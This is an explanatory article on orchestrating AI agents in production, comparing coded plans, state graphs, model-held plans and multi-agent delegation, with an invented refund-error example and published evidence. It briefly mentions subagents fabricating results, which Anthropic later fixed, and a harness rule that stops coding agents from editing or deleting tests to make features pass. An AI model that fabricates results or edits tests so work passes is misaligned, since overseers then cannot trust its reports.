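# Orchestration of AI agents in production: visible plans, explicit state and reproducible failures

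## What an orchestrator does and why long agent runs are hard to diagnose

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. Companies use agents to repair software, answer questions from databases and deal with customers, and one job can take dozens or hundreds of steps. The orchestrator splits the goal into steps and decides which step runs next. It can be code a developer wrote beforehand, the language model itself, or a program the model writes for the job. The choice of orchestrator matters most when a run fails, because it affects whether people can see the plan, replay the failure, find the step that caused it and check that a fix works.

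### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it relies on the software around it, called the harness, to look up an order or pay someone. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for outside software to take an action, such as querying a database or making a payment. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this loop in OpenAI's coding agent Codex and says it is at the core of every AI agent.

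The loop stops when the model responds without calling a tool. *How the agent loop works*, in Anthropic's Claude documentation, describes a short run in which a user asks the agent to fix failing tests. In the first turn, the agent runs the tests and finds three failures. It reads two files in the second turn, then edits one of them and reruns the tests in the third. In the fourth, it reports that all the tests pass and calls no tools. A developer can also stop the loop by capping the number of turns or the money spent, though neither cap is on by default. A cap of two turns would have ended this run before the edit.

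A model's context is the text it can read when it makes its next decision. In Codex, each request is self-contained. The harness resends the whole conversation every time, so each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. State includes the context and everything else that later steps depend on, such as the plan's progress, stored results, and files or records outside the agent.

A trace is the stored record of a run. It lists the model calls and tool calls in order, with their inputs and outputs. In GitHub's command-line agent, for example, each pass through the loop is exactly one model call, and the event log marks the start and end of each pass. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, call this record a trajectory and want each step to include the model's reasoning, the action it proposed, the action that ran and the result. They argue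 that many failures are visible only in the trajectory, because a final answer can look fine on its own.

### How a goal becomes steps

The model can write out a whole plan before anything runs, or it can decide one step at a time. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, put the difference in symbols. Write q for the request, a for an action, o for the observation that comes back, and π for the model's way of choosing. An agent that works step by step picks each action from everything so far:

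a_t ~ π(q, a_1, o_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1})

An agent that plans first produces the full list of actions from the request alone, P ~ π(q), and the harness then executes the list without calling the model. If step k fails, the model writes a new plan from the request and the actions and observations so far, P′ ~ π(q, a_1, o_1, …, a_k, o_k). Both kinds of agent have the same information by the time of the failure, but they differ in how often they use it to choose what to do next.

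For some jobs, a planner can lay out the steps in advance. To answer whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees, an agent looks up Google, looks up Instagram, follows the link from Instagram to its parent, and compares the two headcounts. This plan has four tool calls, and the longest chain of dependent calls is three, since the Google lookup can run in parallel with the Instagram steps. The plan is a directed acyclic graph, a set of steps joined by one-way dependencies that never loop back.

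Otani and colleagues tried both methods on about 3,000 questions of this kind, over structured knowledge bases and Wikipedia, with four language models. They found no evidence that deciding step by step was more accurate, and planning first used between a third and a half of the tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write). They limit the claim to well-defined data tasks and say that working step by step may still be better for exploratory work. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) suggest that the right choice depends on how predictable the environment is. That sounds plausible, but they acknowledge that it still lacks a clean test.

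Both methods grew out of prompting experiments. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, had a model alternate short written thoughts with actions such as a Wikipedia search. A thought only adds text to the context for the next decision. With one or two worked examples in the prompt, the method beat systems trained on thousands of tasks by 34 percentage points in a text-based household game and by 10 on a simulated shopping site. On questions that needed several facts, it did slightly worse than reasoning without tools (27.4% against 29.4%). *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed the household-game results to how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task, not to alternating thoughts with actions. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, May 2023) came seven months after ReAct and was not the first attempt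 to have a language model plan. It used a simple prompt that told GPT-3 to devise a plan and then carry it out, instead of the usual instruction to think step by step. Average accuracy on six sets of arithmetic problems rose from 70.4% to 72.9%, and to 76.7% with further instructions about variables and calculation. Those problems involved no tools, so nothing outside the model could disrupt the plan.

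### A refund that goes wrong

An invented case shows why failures in such a loop are hard to trace. A customer asks an online shop for her money back on order 48213, which cost $40, and an agent handles the request in five steps:

1. Look up the order.
2. Read the refund policy.
3. Set the amount.
4. Pay.
5. Email the customer.

At step 3 the model enters the order number, 48213, as the amount instead of 40. The amount field accepts any number, so no error appears. At step 4 this shop's payment service, which has no upper limit, sends the customer $48,213. Step 5 emails her a confirmation. An agent that replans only when a step fails would also have continued, because no step failed in a way the harness can detect.

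The visible error comes after its cause. An accountant who spots the payment will start with step 4, which ran exactly as the agent requested. An engineer can read backwards through five steps, but agents that resolve issues in software projects often take more than 40. Huo and colleagues describe how a misread instruction at the start can stay hidden until the agent gets stuck much later. An agent can also finish normally with a wrong result, whereas ordinary programs often throw an exception at the point of failure.

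Rerunning the task may not help either, because the model samples its output from a range of likely continuations, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. Suppose the slip with the order number happens once in 200 attempts. An engineer who reruns the task 20 times, starting from the beginning each time, has about a 90% chance of seeing 20 correct refunds. For the same reason, 20 correct refunds after a change to the prompt are weak evidence that the change fixed the problem, since the engineer would probably have seen the same result without it.

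It can also be hard to tell what the model was reading at step 3. The trace of a short run may well hold the full prompt, but long runs overflow the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one call. The harness then compacts the conversation by replacing older messages with something shorter. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early on may not survive this. Bolin explains that in Codex, the shortened version includes an encrypted item that people cannot read. Subagents, which another agent or a script starts for one part of a task, also hide context. If a subagent had set the refund amount, the main agent in Anthropic's design would have received only its final response and none of the steps behind it. Developers can still preserve the record. For example, Anthropic lets them save the full transcript just before compaction, but they have to plan for this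 before the run. Even a complete transcript may lack the reasoning behind a decision, or give a misleading version of it.

After the original run, the money has left the account and the order record shows a refund. If an engineer reruns the task, the model therefore gets a different answer at step 1 than it did the first time, and it may get a different policy at step 2 if someone has edited the page. Worse, a rerun against the live payment service could refund the customer a second time.

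### How small error rates add up

These problems get worse as runs get longer. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time and the job needs every step to succeed. The chance that all n steps succeed is then 0.99^n, which is 95.1% for the five-step refund and about 60.5% for a 50-step job. Roughly two in five 50-step runs would therefore contain at least one error. For a 50-step job to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.98% of the time, or fail about once in 5,000 attempts.

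The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that none are corrected. Checks allow errors to be corrected, which often greatly improves the chance of success. Suppose a check after each step catches 90% of errors and never rejects correct work, and the agent retries each rejected step once with the same 99% chance of success. The chance of getting all 50 steps right then rises from 60.5% to about 94.7%. In the refund case, a line of code comparing the amount with the price paid would have caught the error, provided that it ran before step 4. Once the payment has been made, a retry can't undo it, and someone has to ask for the money back.

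The assumption that steps fail independently is also doubtful. Errors could still average 1% per step but all fall in the one run in ten where something goes wrong early and each step then fails 10% of the time. About 90% of 50-step runs would then be flawless, and nearly all the others would fail. Chen and colleagues call independent compounding a "useful null model" and think errors in real runs cluster more like this. Their main example is Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business over runs that can exceed 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that fell into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. These meltdowns showed no clear link to the context window filling up. The 60.5% is therefore a baseline to compare real agents with, but a poor forecast for any one of them. If failures do cluster,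 an engineer should probably spend less time looking for the step with the highest average error rate and more time looking for what makes a run start to fail.

### What developers report

The refund example is made up, but developers do report trouble with the order of steps and with state. In *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) collected 22,848 closed issues (reports and requests filed on a project's page) from 21 open-source multi-agent projects. A language model picked out 2,335 that seemed to concern multi-agent problems, and the first author reviewed those by hand and kept 944. Orchestration and execution was the largest category, with 22.0% of the issues, followed by memory and state management with 14.7%.

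Faulty handoffs between agents (62 issues) and steps running in the wrong order (40) were the most common complaints about orchestration. One developer found that a component meant to run agents in sequence never got past the first agent. Among the problems with state, 42 issues involved context lost between agents and 36 involved agents with inconsistent versions of the same state.

These are shares of the issues people chose to report, not of failed runs, and 13.2% of the 944 are feature requests. The study left out issues that involved only a single agent, which surely raises the share for coordination, and one author did most of the categorizing. The issues date from before mid-November 2025, so the projects have had a year to change. Within those limits, the ranking seems believable for people who build with several agents, but it is little evidence about a single agent handling a refund.

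Of 128 unsolved issues in the study, 27 involved difficulty in reproducing the problem. Rehman and colleagues give the example of an intermittent error that varied from user to user. It came from a model instance that several agents shared. This was an ordinary software bug, but it would have been easy to blame on the model's randomness.

### Four places for the plan and the record

Engineers take four positions on where the plan and the record of the work should live. Some want a developer to fix the order of the five refund steps in program code, leaving the model only the judgement within each step. Others would keep the plan in the model's context, so that the model can change course as soon as the order record contains something unexpected. A third group would have the model write the plan as a program that people or other software can inspect before any money moves. A fourth group focuses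 more on the record than the plan. They want the harness to store each step with its inputs and outputs, whoever decides the steps, so that an engineer can go back to step 3 and see where 48213 came from.

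## The case for writing the plan in program code

Engineers who want the plan in program code argue that code should decide which step runs next and call the model only where a step needs judgment. Looping, branching, ordering steps and stopping need exact execution, which a program provides every time. Tasks such as summarizing a page or judging a complaint have no single right answer, and language models are good at them.

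In most agents, the model picks the next tool on every pass through a loop instead of following a plan written in code. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) compared Codex CLI, OpenCode and a small research prototype called Ark, and found that all three work this way. Hu's *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) classed 42 of 70 open-source agent projects as loops of this kind.

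### Eight web pages

*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the case with a small job that involves fetching eight web pages, summarizing each one and writing a report. If the model runs the job, it decides at every turn whether to fetch another page, summarize one or start the report, so it may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early. With the plan in code, a three-line loop goes through the list of pages and calls the model only to summarize. The loop visits all eight pages, whatever the quality of the summaries.

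Suppose a model makes 17 decisions in a run (eight fetches, eight summaries and the report) and gets each one right 99% of the time. About 84% of runs would then be entirely correct. At 99.99% per decision, 99.8% would be. Qi and colleagues stress that no model reaches 100%, and call it a category error to give exact work to a system that samples its output.

That is true, but nobody needs a guarantee if this kind of failure is much rarer than every other kind, and developers write bugs too. A better argument seems to be that the loop takes only three lines to write, so there is little reason to accept even a small risk.

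Qi and colleagues argue that forcing the model's output into a fixed format is not enough, because it guarantees the output's form but not its content. The refund agent's 48213, for example, was a valid number. They consider having the model write a plan first also insufficient for the same reason, since the model samples the plan too and the harness then executes any mistakes in it.

### Rules in a prompt

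Developers often write a procedure into the prompt and ask the model to follow it. Qi and colleagues give an example from one of their own agents, which adds features to a codebase. The agent must name each test file after its source file, run the linter (a program that finds common coding mistakes) before any commit, and open a draft before asking for review. The model will follow each rule with some probability. If the procedure is written as a program instead, the code runs the linter before the commit, and the model can't change that order.

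Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, measured how quickly compliance falls as a prompt gains rules. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules, such as a required first word or a list of forbidden words, and a program checked every rule. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed all of them in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. If rules failed independently, the model would have followed each rule 99.4% of the time with 10 rules and 96.5% with 40. So extra rules seem to make the model worse at following each rule, as well as giving it more chances to break one.

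These were rules about wording, whereas agent procedures are largely about order. Qi and colleagues say that models forget the rules about order first, but their evidence is thin. They cite two benchmarks from 2023 and 2024. One, FollowBench, adds at most five constraints on things like style and format, according to Kutomanov's 2026 review in *Instruction Capacity*. In a test covered by the same review, the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of prompts from real agent applications. In a 2026 experiment, also covered there, repeating the instructions at the end of the prompt often brought compliance back to between 90% and 100%. Repetition takes much less work than rewriting an agent as a program, but it doesn't guarantee compliance.

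The best-known business case comes from the software company Salesforce. AI agents at one of its customers, Vivint, did not consistently send satisfaction surveys, so Salesforce replaced the model's decision with a fixed trigger, according to Windows Report's *Salesforce Moves Away From LLM Use Over Enterprise AI Reliability Concerns*. An analyst's blog post, *What the “Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs” crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy*, adds that customers saw models skip steps when given more than eight instructions. Salesforce now says that models produce "likely outcomes, not guaranteed ones." A spokesperson quoted in The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* denied that the company was backing away from language models.

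None of these accounts gives a failure rate, and Salesforce sells the tools for setting fixed rules. Still, sending a survey after every visit takes no judgment, so a trigger was the obvious choice.

### What each model call reads

Putting the plan in code also changes the model's context. In an agent loop, the context grows with every step. Qi and colleagues propose tying context to function calls instead. Each model call receives all the context held by the functions that called it. When the call finishes, its caller keeps a short summary and drops the rest.

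Suppose each web page is 5,000 tokens long and each summary is 200. In an agent loop, when the model summarizes the eighth page, it reads eight pages and seven summaries, or 41,400 tokens. Under the proposed rule, it reads one page and seven summaries, or 6,400 tokens.

Qi and colleagues conclude that context length depends on call depth (the number of nested calls open at once), not the number of steps. This holds only if each function makes a limited number of calls. In the example, the depth never changes, but the caller collects one summary per page. With 800 pages, the final report would have to draw on 160,000 tokens of summaries. A developer could summarize the summaries in batches, but each extra layer loses more detail.

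A summary can also leave out a fact that a later step needs. The harness keeps the full record of every call, so an engineer can find what the summary dropped, but the model running the later step can't see that record.

Testing is also easier in this design, because each model call looks like an ordinary function with declared input and output types. A developer can replace the call with a fixed reply and test the code around it. For the refund agent, the developer would supply 48213 as the model's reply and check that the program rejects the refund. This test gives the same result every time, unlike a rerun of the whole task.

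### Graph Harness

Hu would have the harness store the plan as a graph and execute it under strict rules. The argument borrows from scheduling, the branch of computing that deals with which waiting task should run next. A scheduler works from a ready set, which contains every step that could start now. Write V for the steps and E for the dependencies between them. The ready set in state s is then

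U(s) = {v ∈ V : v is waiting, and u has finished for every (u, v) ∈ E}

For the refund, the ready set begins as {look up order, read policy}, because neither step depends on the other. Once both finish, it becomes {set amount}.

Hu describes the agent loop as a scheduler whose ready set never holds more than one step. The model's output determines that step, and nobody can inspect the policy behind the choice. Hu acknowledges that some loops now issue several tool calls at once, but the model's output still determines which calls are grouped. In a graph, the harness determines the grouping from the dependencies.

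The proposed system, Graph Harness, fixes the steps and dependencies while a version of the plan is running. Any change to them creates a new version, so an engineer can look up the plan behind every entry in the trace. In an agent loop, by contrast, the model can change its plan halfway through and leave no clear record of which plan each action followed.

Graph Harness has three separate layers. A planner writes the graph and may itself be a language model, a runtime carries the graph out, and a recovery layer deals with failures. The recovery layer has three options and must exhaust each before trying the next:

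1. Retry the step unchanged, which suits a network timeout.
2. Patch the step's settings, for example after its output fails a check.
3. Ask the planner for a new version of the plan.

This stops an agent from retrying forever or throwing away a good plan after one timeout. But because the order is fixed, if the plan lacks a necessary step, the harness must still go through a pointless retry and patch before it can add one. Retries can also do harm. If the payment service times out after the money has moved, a second attempt may pay the customer twice, so Hu gives steps with irreversible effects a tighter retry limit.

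Every step has a time limit τ_v and a retry budget b_v, so Hu can bound how long one version of a plan runs. Excluding time spent waiting for people, the total is at most the sum of τ_v(b_v + 1) over all steps. Six steps, each with a 30-second limit and two retries, would finish within nine minutes.

They could still finish with a wrong result. If the check on step v correctly passes its output with probability p_v, and the checks err independently, Hu's guarantee that all outputs are correct holds with a probability equal to the product of the p_v. For six checks at 95% each, that is about 74%. The graph therefore also suffers from compounding error, the main complaint against the agent loop. Checks written in code can get very close to 100%, but checks that rely on another model often can't.

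Graph Harness is a design that has not been implemented, and Hu has no experimental results. Hu estimates that a minimal version would take 3,300 to 6,500 lines of code, compared with 300 to 500 for a simple agent loop. In Hu's survey of existing projects, three of the four graph-based projects showed runaway recovery loops, but none of the seven built as state machines did. In a state machine, explicit rules govern every transition. Hu uses this finding to argue for tight restrictions, but admits that the classification was subjective. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that using a graph does not by itself prevent runaway loops.

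### How a state graph works

Working graph systems do exist. Hu calls LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, the most widely adopted one for agents. In LangChain's *Graph API*, part of the current documentation, a graph has three parts:

- The state is a shared set of named values, usually with declared types.
- Nodes are functions that read the state, do some work and return updates to it. A node can call a model or run ordinary code.
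- Edges determine which node runs next. A fixed edge always leads to the same node, while a conditional edge calls a function that reads the state and returns the name of the next node.

By default, LangGraph overwrites an old value with the new one, but a developer can choose to merge them, for instance by appending to a list. The graph runs in rounds, and nodes in the same round run in parallel. Before the first run, the developer compiles the graph, which catches structural faults such as a disconnected node. Unlike Graph Harness, LangGraph allows loops. Its default limit is 10,007 rounds, which seems far too high to stop a runaway agent before it gets expensive.

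Here is the refund as a state graph, with an amount check before payment:

```
look up order --+
                +--> set amount --> check amount --+-- within price --> pay --> email customer
read policy ----+                                  |

+-- above price ---> ask an employee
```

The model sets the amount, code compares it with the price paid, and a conditional edge sends the run to "pay" or "ask an employee." When the model enters 48213 as the amount, the run stops before it pays out any money.

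LangGraph can save a checkpoint, a copy of the state, after every round. When the run pauses for the employee, the history would look like this, leaving out an empty checkpoint from the very start:

| Saved after | New in the state | Next node |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's request | Order number: 48213 | Look up order; read policy |
| Look up order; read policy | Price paid: 40; text of the policy | Set amount |
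| Set amount | Refund amount: 48213 | Check amount |
| Check amount | Result: above price | Ask an employee |

A developer can see from the second row that the correct price was already in the state when the model set the amount, and from the third that the error occurred at that step. LangChain's *Checkpointers* lists what else each checkpoint holds, including the updates each node wrote, any errors and a link to the previous checkpoint. The list does not include the prompt that the model read inside "set amount." To see it, the developer needs a separate trace or a node that writes its prompt to the state.

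The developer can also go back to the checkpoint before "set amount," change a value or the prompt, and continue on a new branch, leaving the original history intact. A tutorial from the database company Aerospike reloads a refund run this way from the point where the agent has identified the order but not yet decided the outcome, so the lookup does not run again.

LangChain's *Use time-travel* describes continuing from an old checkpoint as "replay," but only the steps before the checkpoint come from the record. Later steps run live, including model calls and payments, so the developer should add a pause before the "pay" step.

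This makes a rare error much easier to study. After changing the prompt, the developer can run "set amount" 600 times on the same saved inputs without rerunning the rest of the job. If the error rate were still 1 in 200, the chance of getting all 600 amounts right would be only about 5%.

### Objections

The amount check prevents the original refund error. Fixing the order of the steps in code would not have prevented it, because they already ran in the right order. A developer could go further and let the model choose only between a full refund, a half refund and no refund, with code calculating the amount. That works when the policy is simple enough to turn into code. If the model still has to apply the policy, a fixed sequence leaves it as error-prone as before. *RuleTrek* (2026) tested 11 models on applying rules to complex cases, and the best, GPT-6.1-Sol, averaged only 60% even when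 given a verified set of the relevant rules.

Checking an agent's actions also doesn't require writing the whole plan as a graph. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) turns written manuals into tests on an agent's tool calls, such as a rule that the agent must check the inventory before it assigns someone to collect an item. The tests are used to grade finished runs, but a harness could apply similar ones before each call goes through and leave the rest of the plan to the model. In the refund case, a payment tool that rejects any amount above the price paid would have stopped the error in a plain agent loop. The case for coded checks on dangerous actions therefore looks stronger than the case for putting the whole plan in code.

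The graph may be wrong. A planner can omit a dependency, add a false one, or require two alternative fixes to both succeed when either would do. Graph Harness rejects plans with cycles or unreachable steps, and a check on a step's output may reveal a missing input. But if the planner leaves out "read policy" and the only check on the amount is that it doesn't exceed the price, every step will succeed and some customers will get refunds they aren't entitled to. Qi and colleagues' complaint about model-written plans applies to Graph Harness whenever its planner is a model. A developer's graph can be just as wrong, and its mistakes affect every customer instead of one in 200, but they are the same on every run, so reviews and tests are more likely to catch them.

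In many graphs, a model still chooses the branch. A conditional edge is ordinary code, but the value it reads may come from a model, such as a judgment on whether a refund request looks fraudulent. Qi and colleagues also let a function prompt the model to choose the next stage, as long as the program defines the options. This guarantees that the agent stays on permitted paths, which is useful, but not that it takes the right one.

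Even the weaker guarantee depends on which tools each step can use. Qi and colleagues let the model use any tool a step calls for. If the model has access to the payment tool while setting the amount, it can pay before the check runs. The developer has to withhold that tool until the "pay" step.

Some tasks have no known structure to write down. Qi and colleagues limit their claim to work whose structure is known in advance, and concede that open-ended research and brainstorming may go better with the model in charge. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (2026), which examines fixed stages for translating old business software, also accepts that control by the model suits exploratory tasks. Hu excludes research, creative writing and jobs like "investigate the outage and fix whatever is broken," where the repair depends on what the investigation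 finds.

It is hard to say how much work that leaves. Hu expects most software engineering to qualify, including bug fixes. But a bug fix is often much like the outage, because nobody knows what to change until they have found the cause. In Hu's own example of a bug fix, the plan includes two alternative patches before the agent has read any of the code.

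## The case for letting the model keep the plan in its context

When an engineer investigates an outage, each finding determines where to look next. Some developers want agents to work this way, with the plan held as text in the model's context so that the model can revise it whenever a result comes back. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, from December 2024, distinguishes workflows, in which code written beforehand sets the path, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and picks its own tools. It recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. Others go further and would start almost every job with a plain agent loop.

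### Browser Use starts again

Browser Use, a company whose agents operate web browsers, built its first agents with thousands of lines of code around the model. In *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Frameworks*, co-founder Zunic says they worked until the team tried to change anything, and that "every experiment fought the framework." The team threw the agent away and rebuilt it as a loop of model calls and tool calls.

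Zunic argues that a planning module or a verification layer hard-codes its designer's guess about how the model should work. AI companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that succeed, and the models learn more patterns than a framework's designer can anticipate. The old agent gave the model a small set of actions such as click, type and scroll, while the new one lets it send Chrome any low-level command, so it can try another approach when one fails. Developers then add restrictions where tests show a need.

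In his "bitter lesson" essay, the AI researcher Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Raykar applies this to products built on language models in *Artisanal shims for the bitter lesson age*, arguing that developers may need a prescribed workflow while models are weak at a task, but should make it easy to remove. Raykar points out that the standing instructions in OpenAI's Codex shrank from about 300 lines to 100 when a newer model arrived.

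Browser Use still had to modify the plain loop. Its agents often stopped too early, because the loop ended whenever the model responded without a tool call, so the team added a "done" tool that the model must call to finish. Each snapshot of a web page also took up at least 50 kilobytes, so after 20 of them the context held a megabyte of mostly outdated pages. The harness now keeps only the last few. Zunic treats such fixes as routine operations work, along with retries and recovering lost connections. But choosing which pages the model can still read is a decision about state, and it can cause failures like any other such decision.

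Zunic gives no success rates from before and after the rewrite, and admits that models improved a lot in between. The account is decent evidence that a small loop is easier to change, but much weaker evidence that it does the job better.

The team behind Strands Agents, a toolkit that came out of work at Amazon Web Services, similarly reports that Amazon teams building production agents found that frameworks designed for earlier models hindered newer ones. In its "model-driven approach," developers describe what success looks like and what each tool does, then leave the order of steps to the model. If a call fails, the model looks for an alternative, so developers don't have to program one. The team offers no measurements either, and it still recommends graphs where compliance rules require a particular sequence.

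### What better models made unnecessary

Anthropic has published more specific evidence, though it sells the models in question. Its *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that wrapped up its work too early as it neared its context limit, so engineers had the harness clear the context and start afresh. With Opus 4.5, the problem disappeared and the resets became "dead weight."

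The same article gives scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, for agents that summarize their own past context. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% regardless of its budget for summarizing. In the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 84%. A better model can therefore improve a loop's results a lot without any new control code. Anthropic didn't report scores for an agent with a fixed plan, so we can't tell whether one would have gained less.

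A later experiment is more informative because an engineer removed parts of a working system. Anthropic had built a harness that produced whole applications with three agents: a planner, a generator that wrote the code and an evaluator that tested it. With Opus 4.5, the generator worked in sprints of one feature each. With Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped the sprints, and the generator still worked coherently for more than two hours. The engineer kept the planner because without it the generator started coding straight away and built a less ambitious application. The engineer also kept the evaluator, which found, among other things, that the record button in a music program didn't record anything.

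The engineer had first stripped the harness down all at once. The results got worse and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered, so the engineer switched to removing one component at a time. That approach seems better than assuming that less structure always works best. Raykar also warns that training won't solve the problems of retries and reliable execution. In the refund example, a better model should enter the wrong amount less often. But if the payment service times out, even a perfect model needs an external record to know whether the money moved.

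### Where the model keeps its plan

The simplest option is to put the whole procedure in the system prompt, the standing instructions that go with every request. The agent then reads all five refund steps before each decision and works out from the conversation which it has finished. In one experiment, this approach did better than a LangGraph version of the same procedures, according to noze's *Loop, graph or prompt*.

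When nobody has written a procedure, the model can write a to-do list and update it as it works. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a tool for this from its launch. *Agent Design Is Still Hard* (Ronacher, 2025) points out that the tool only returns the list the model has just sent it. This can still help, because it puts a fresh copy of the plan at the end of the context. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) gives the same reason for a to-do file in Manus, a general-purpose agent that makes about 50 tool calls in a typical task. Over a run that long, a model may lose track of a goal that appears only at the beginning.

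To-do lists were one of the guesses that became outdated as models improved. According to Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026), Claude Code's early models lost track of their tasks even with a list, so the harness reminded them every five turns. Later models treated the reminders as instructions to stick to the list, even when they should have changed course. Anthropic replaced the list with tasks that can depend on one another and that several agents can share.

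Then, on August 14, 2026, it switched off both tools by default for its newer models. Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.233 Major Update*, reports that on one task the agent took seven turns and cost $0.405 with the tools, compared with five turns and $0.323 without them. According to Schmid, in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, Manus also replaced its constantly rewritten file, which had used about 30% of its tokens, with a planner subagent.

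But people also read those lists. Claude now explains its plan in prose, so users no longer get a checklist showing how far a long job has progressed. In its documentation, Anthropic says to turn the tools back on only for an application that reads the list, for instance to log activity. An engineer may still need a written plan to diagnose failures, even when the model can work without one.

Files can hold a plan for longer than the context can. In Manus, the harness can drop a web page from the context if it keeps the address, which lets the agent fetch the page again. Ji argues that any irreversible cut is risky because nobody can predict which detail will matter ten steps later. The quality of an agent's notes depends on the model. Anthropic had Claude models keep notes while playing a Pokémon game. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had got no further than the second town and had 31 files,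 including two almost identical ones about caterpillar Pokémon. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had won three gym badges and had ten organized files, including a list of lessons from its failures.

ZenML, a company that collects case studies of AI systems, describes an earlier Anthropic coding harness that used files more strictly. An initial agent writes a list of features and a progress file, and later sessions start by reading them. The coding agent may mark a feature as passing but may not edit or delete a test item, according to a guide from the training company JR Academy. The model still decides how to build each feature, but it can't shorten the list to make the job easier.

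### A lead agent that delegates

A model can also hand out parts of its plan to other agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes the agents behind Claude's Research feature. A run goes as follows:

1. The lead agent works out an approach and saves its plan to a memory outside the context, because the harness cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens.
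2. It starts several subagents, typically three to five at once. Each gets an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and limits on its part of the task.
3. The subagents search in parallel, judge what they find and report back.
4. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether to revise the plan or start more subagents.
5. A separate agent matches the claims in the final report to their sources.

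Early versions started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. Vague assignments also caused problems. When subagents were told only to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The engineers responded by adding rules of thumb to the prompt, such as using one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls to find a simple fact.

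Anthropic's multi-agent system, with Opus 4 leading Sonnet 4 subagents, scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. Anthropic's agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so delegation took nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. On BrowseComp, the number of tokens explained 80% of the variation in performance, and Anthropic says that multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens. The 90.2% gain may therefore be due more to the larger token budget than to the lead agent's planning. Anthropic also considered most coding tasks a poor fit for multi-agent systems because their parts depend on each other too much.

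When users complained that agents missed obvious information, the engineers couldn't tell whether the cause was a bad query, a poor source or a broken tool until they added full tracing. Small changes to the lead agent also altered the subagents' behavior unpredictably, so a fix in one place could cause a failure in another. The model chose the steps, but because restarting a long run was expensive, the engineers used ordinary code to save checkpoints and resume from the point of an error. When they updated the software, they kept the old version running alongside the new one so that agents in the middle of a job wouldn't break.

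Anthropic has since given that code a larger role. Its *Scaling Managed Agents*, from April 2026, describes a hosted service for long-running agents. In the first design, the harness, the working files and the record of the run shared one container (an isolated environment for running software). If the container failed, the record was lost. A bug in the harness and a lost network connection looked the same from outside, and engineers often couldn't look inside because the container held users' data. The new design keeps a log outside the container, which the harness can add to but not rewrite. After a crash, a new harness reads the log and continues from the last event. The model can also look up earlier events that are no longer in its context.

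In July 2026, Anthropic capped Claude Code by default at 200 subagents per session and 20 at a time, to stop runaway delegation. Updates that month also made the main agent wait for unfinished subagents "instead of fabricating results." The research system had relied on advice in a prompt to prevent excessive delegation. These are different products, but the caps suggest that some controls were still needed even with better models.

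### The refund on a to-do list

Supporters of the plain loop say it is easier to debug because one ordered transcript contains everything the model read and did. Anthropic warned in 2024 that frameworks often add layers that hide the prompts and responses. Ronacher's team had this problem with a toolkit that presents different companies' models in a common format. When they used Anthropic's web search tool through the toolkit, it routinely destroyed the message history, and they never fully worked out why.

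Suppose the refund agent keeps a to-do list and includes a check on the amount:

| Turn | What the agent does | Items still open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes the list | Look up order; read policy; set amount; compare amount with price; pay; email customer |
| 2 | Looks up the order (price paid: $40) and reads the policy | Unchanged |
| 3 | Rewrites the list | Set amount and pay; email customer |
| 4 | Pays $48,213 | Unchanged |
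| 5 | Emails the customer and marks everything as done | None |

With the full transcript, an engineer can read back from the payment and find the problem in a few minutes. The correct price was in the context from turn 2, and the comparison disappeared from the plan at turn 3. The engineer doesn't have to match a graph's checkpoints with a separate log of prompts. Finding the problem is harder with a lead agent and five subagents, because the engineer has to read six transcripts side by side.

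Now suppose the agent keeps the list in a file and overwrites it with each update, and the harness has since compacted the conversation. The engineer finds every item ticked and no sign that the agent ever planned a comparison. Hu's complaint about agent loops applies here, because no earlier version of the plan survives to audit.

Good logging solves part of this problem. Claude Code's original tool sent the whole list with every update, so a complete trace contained every version. Anthropic later split this into a separate call for each new item and each change of status. An engineer can search such a log for the point where "compare amount with price" disappeared. But the log doesn't show whether the model was following the list, and it records the list only if the model uses the tool, which Anthropic's newer models no longer have by default. If the plan is a paragraph of prose at turn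 1 and the model never mentions the comparison again, no log entry shows when it dropped the check.

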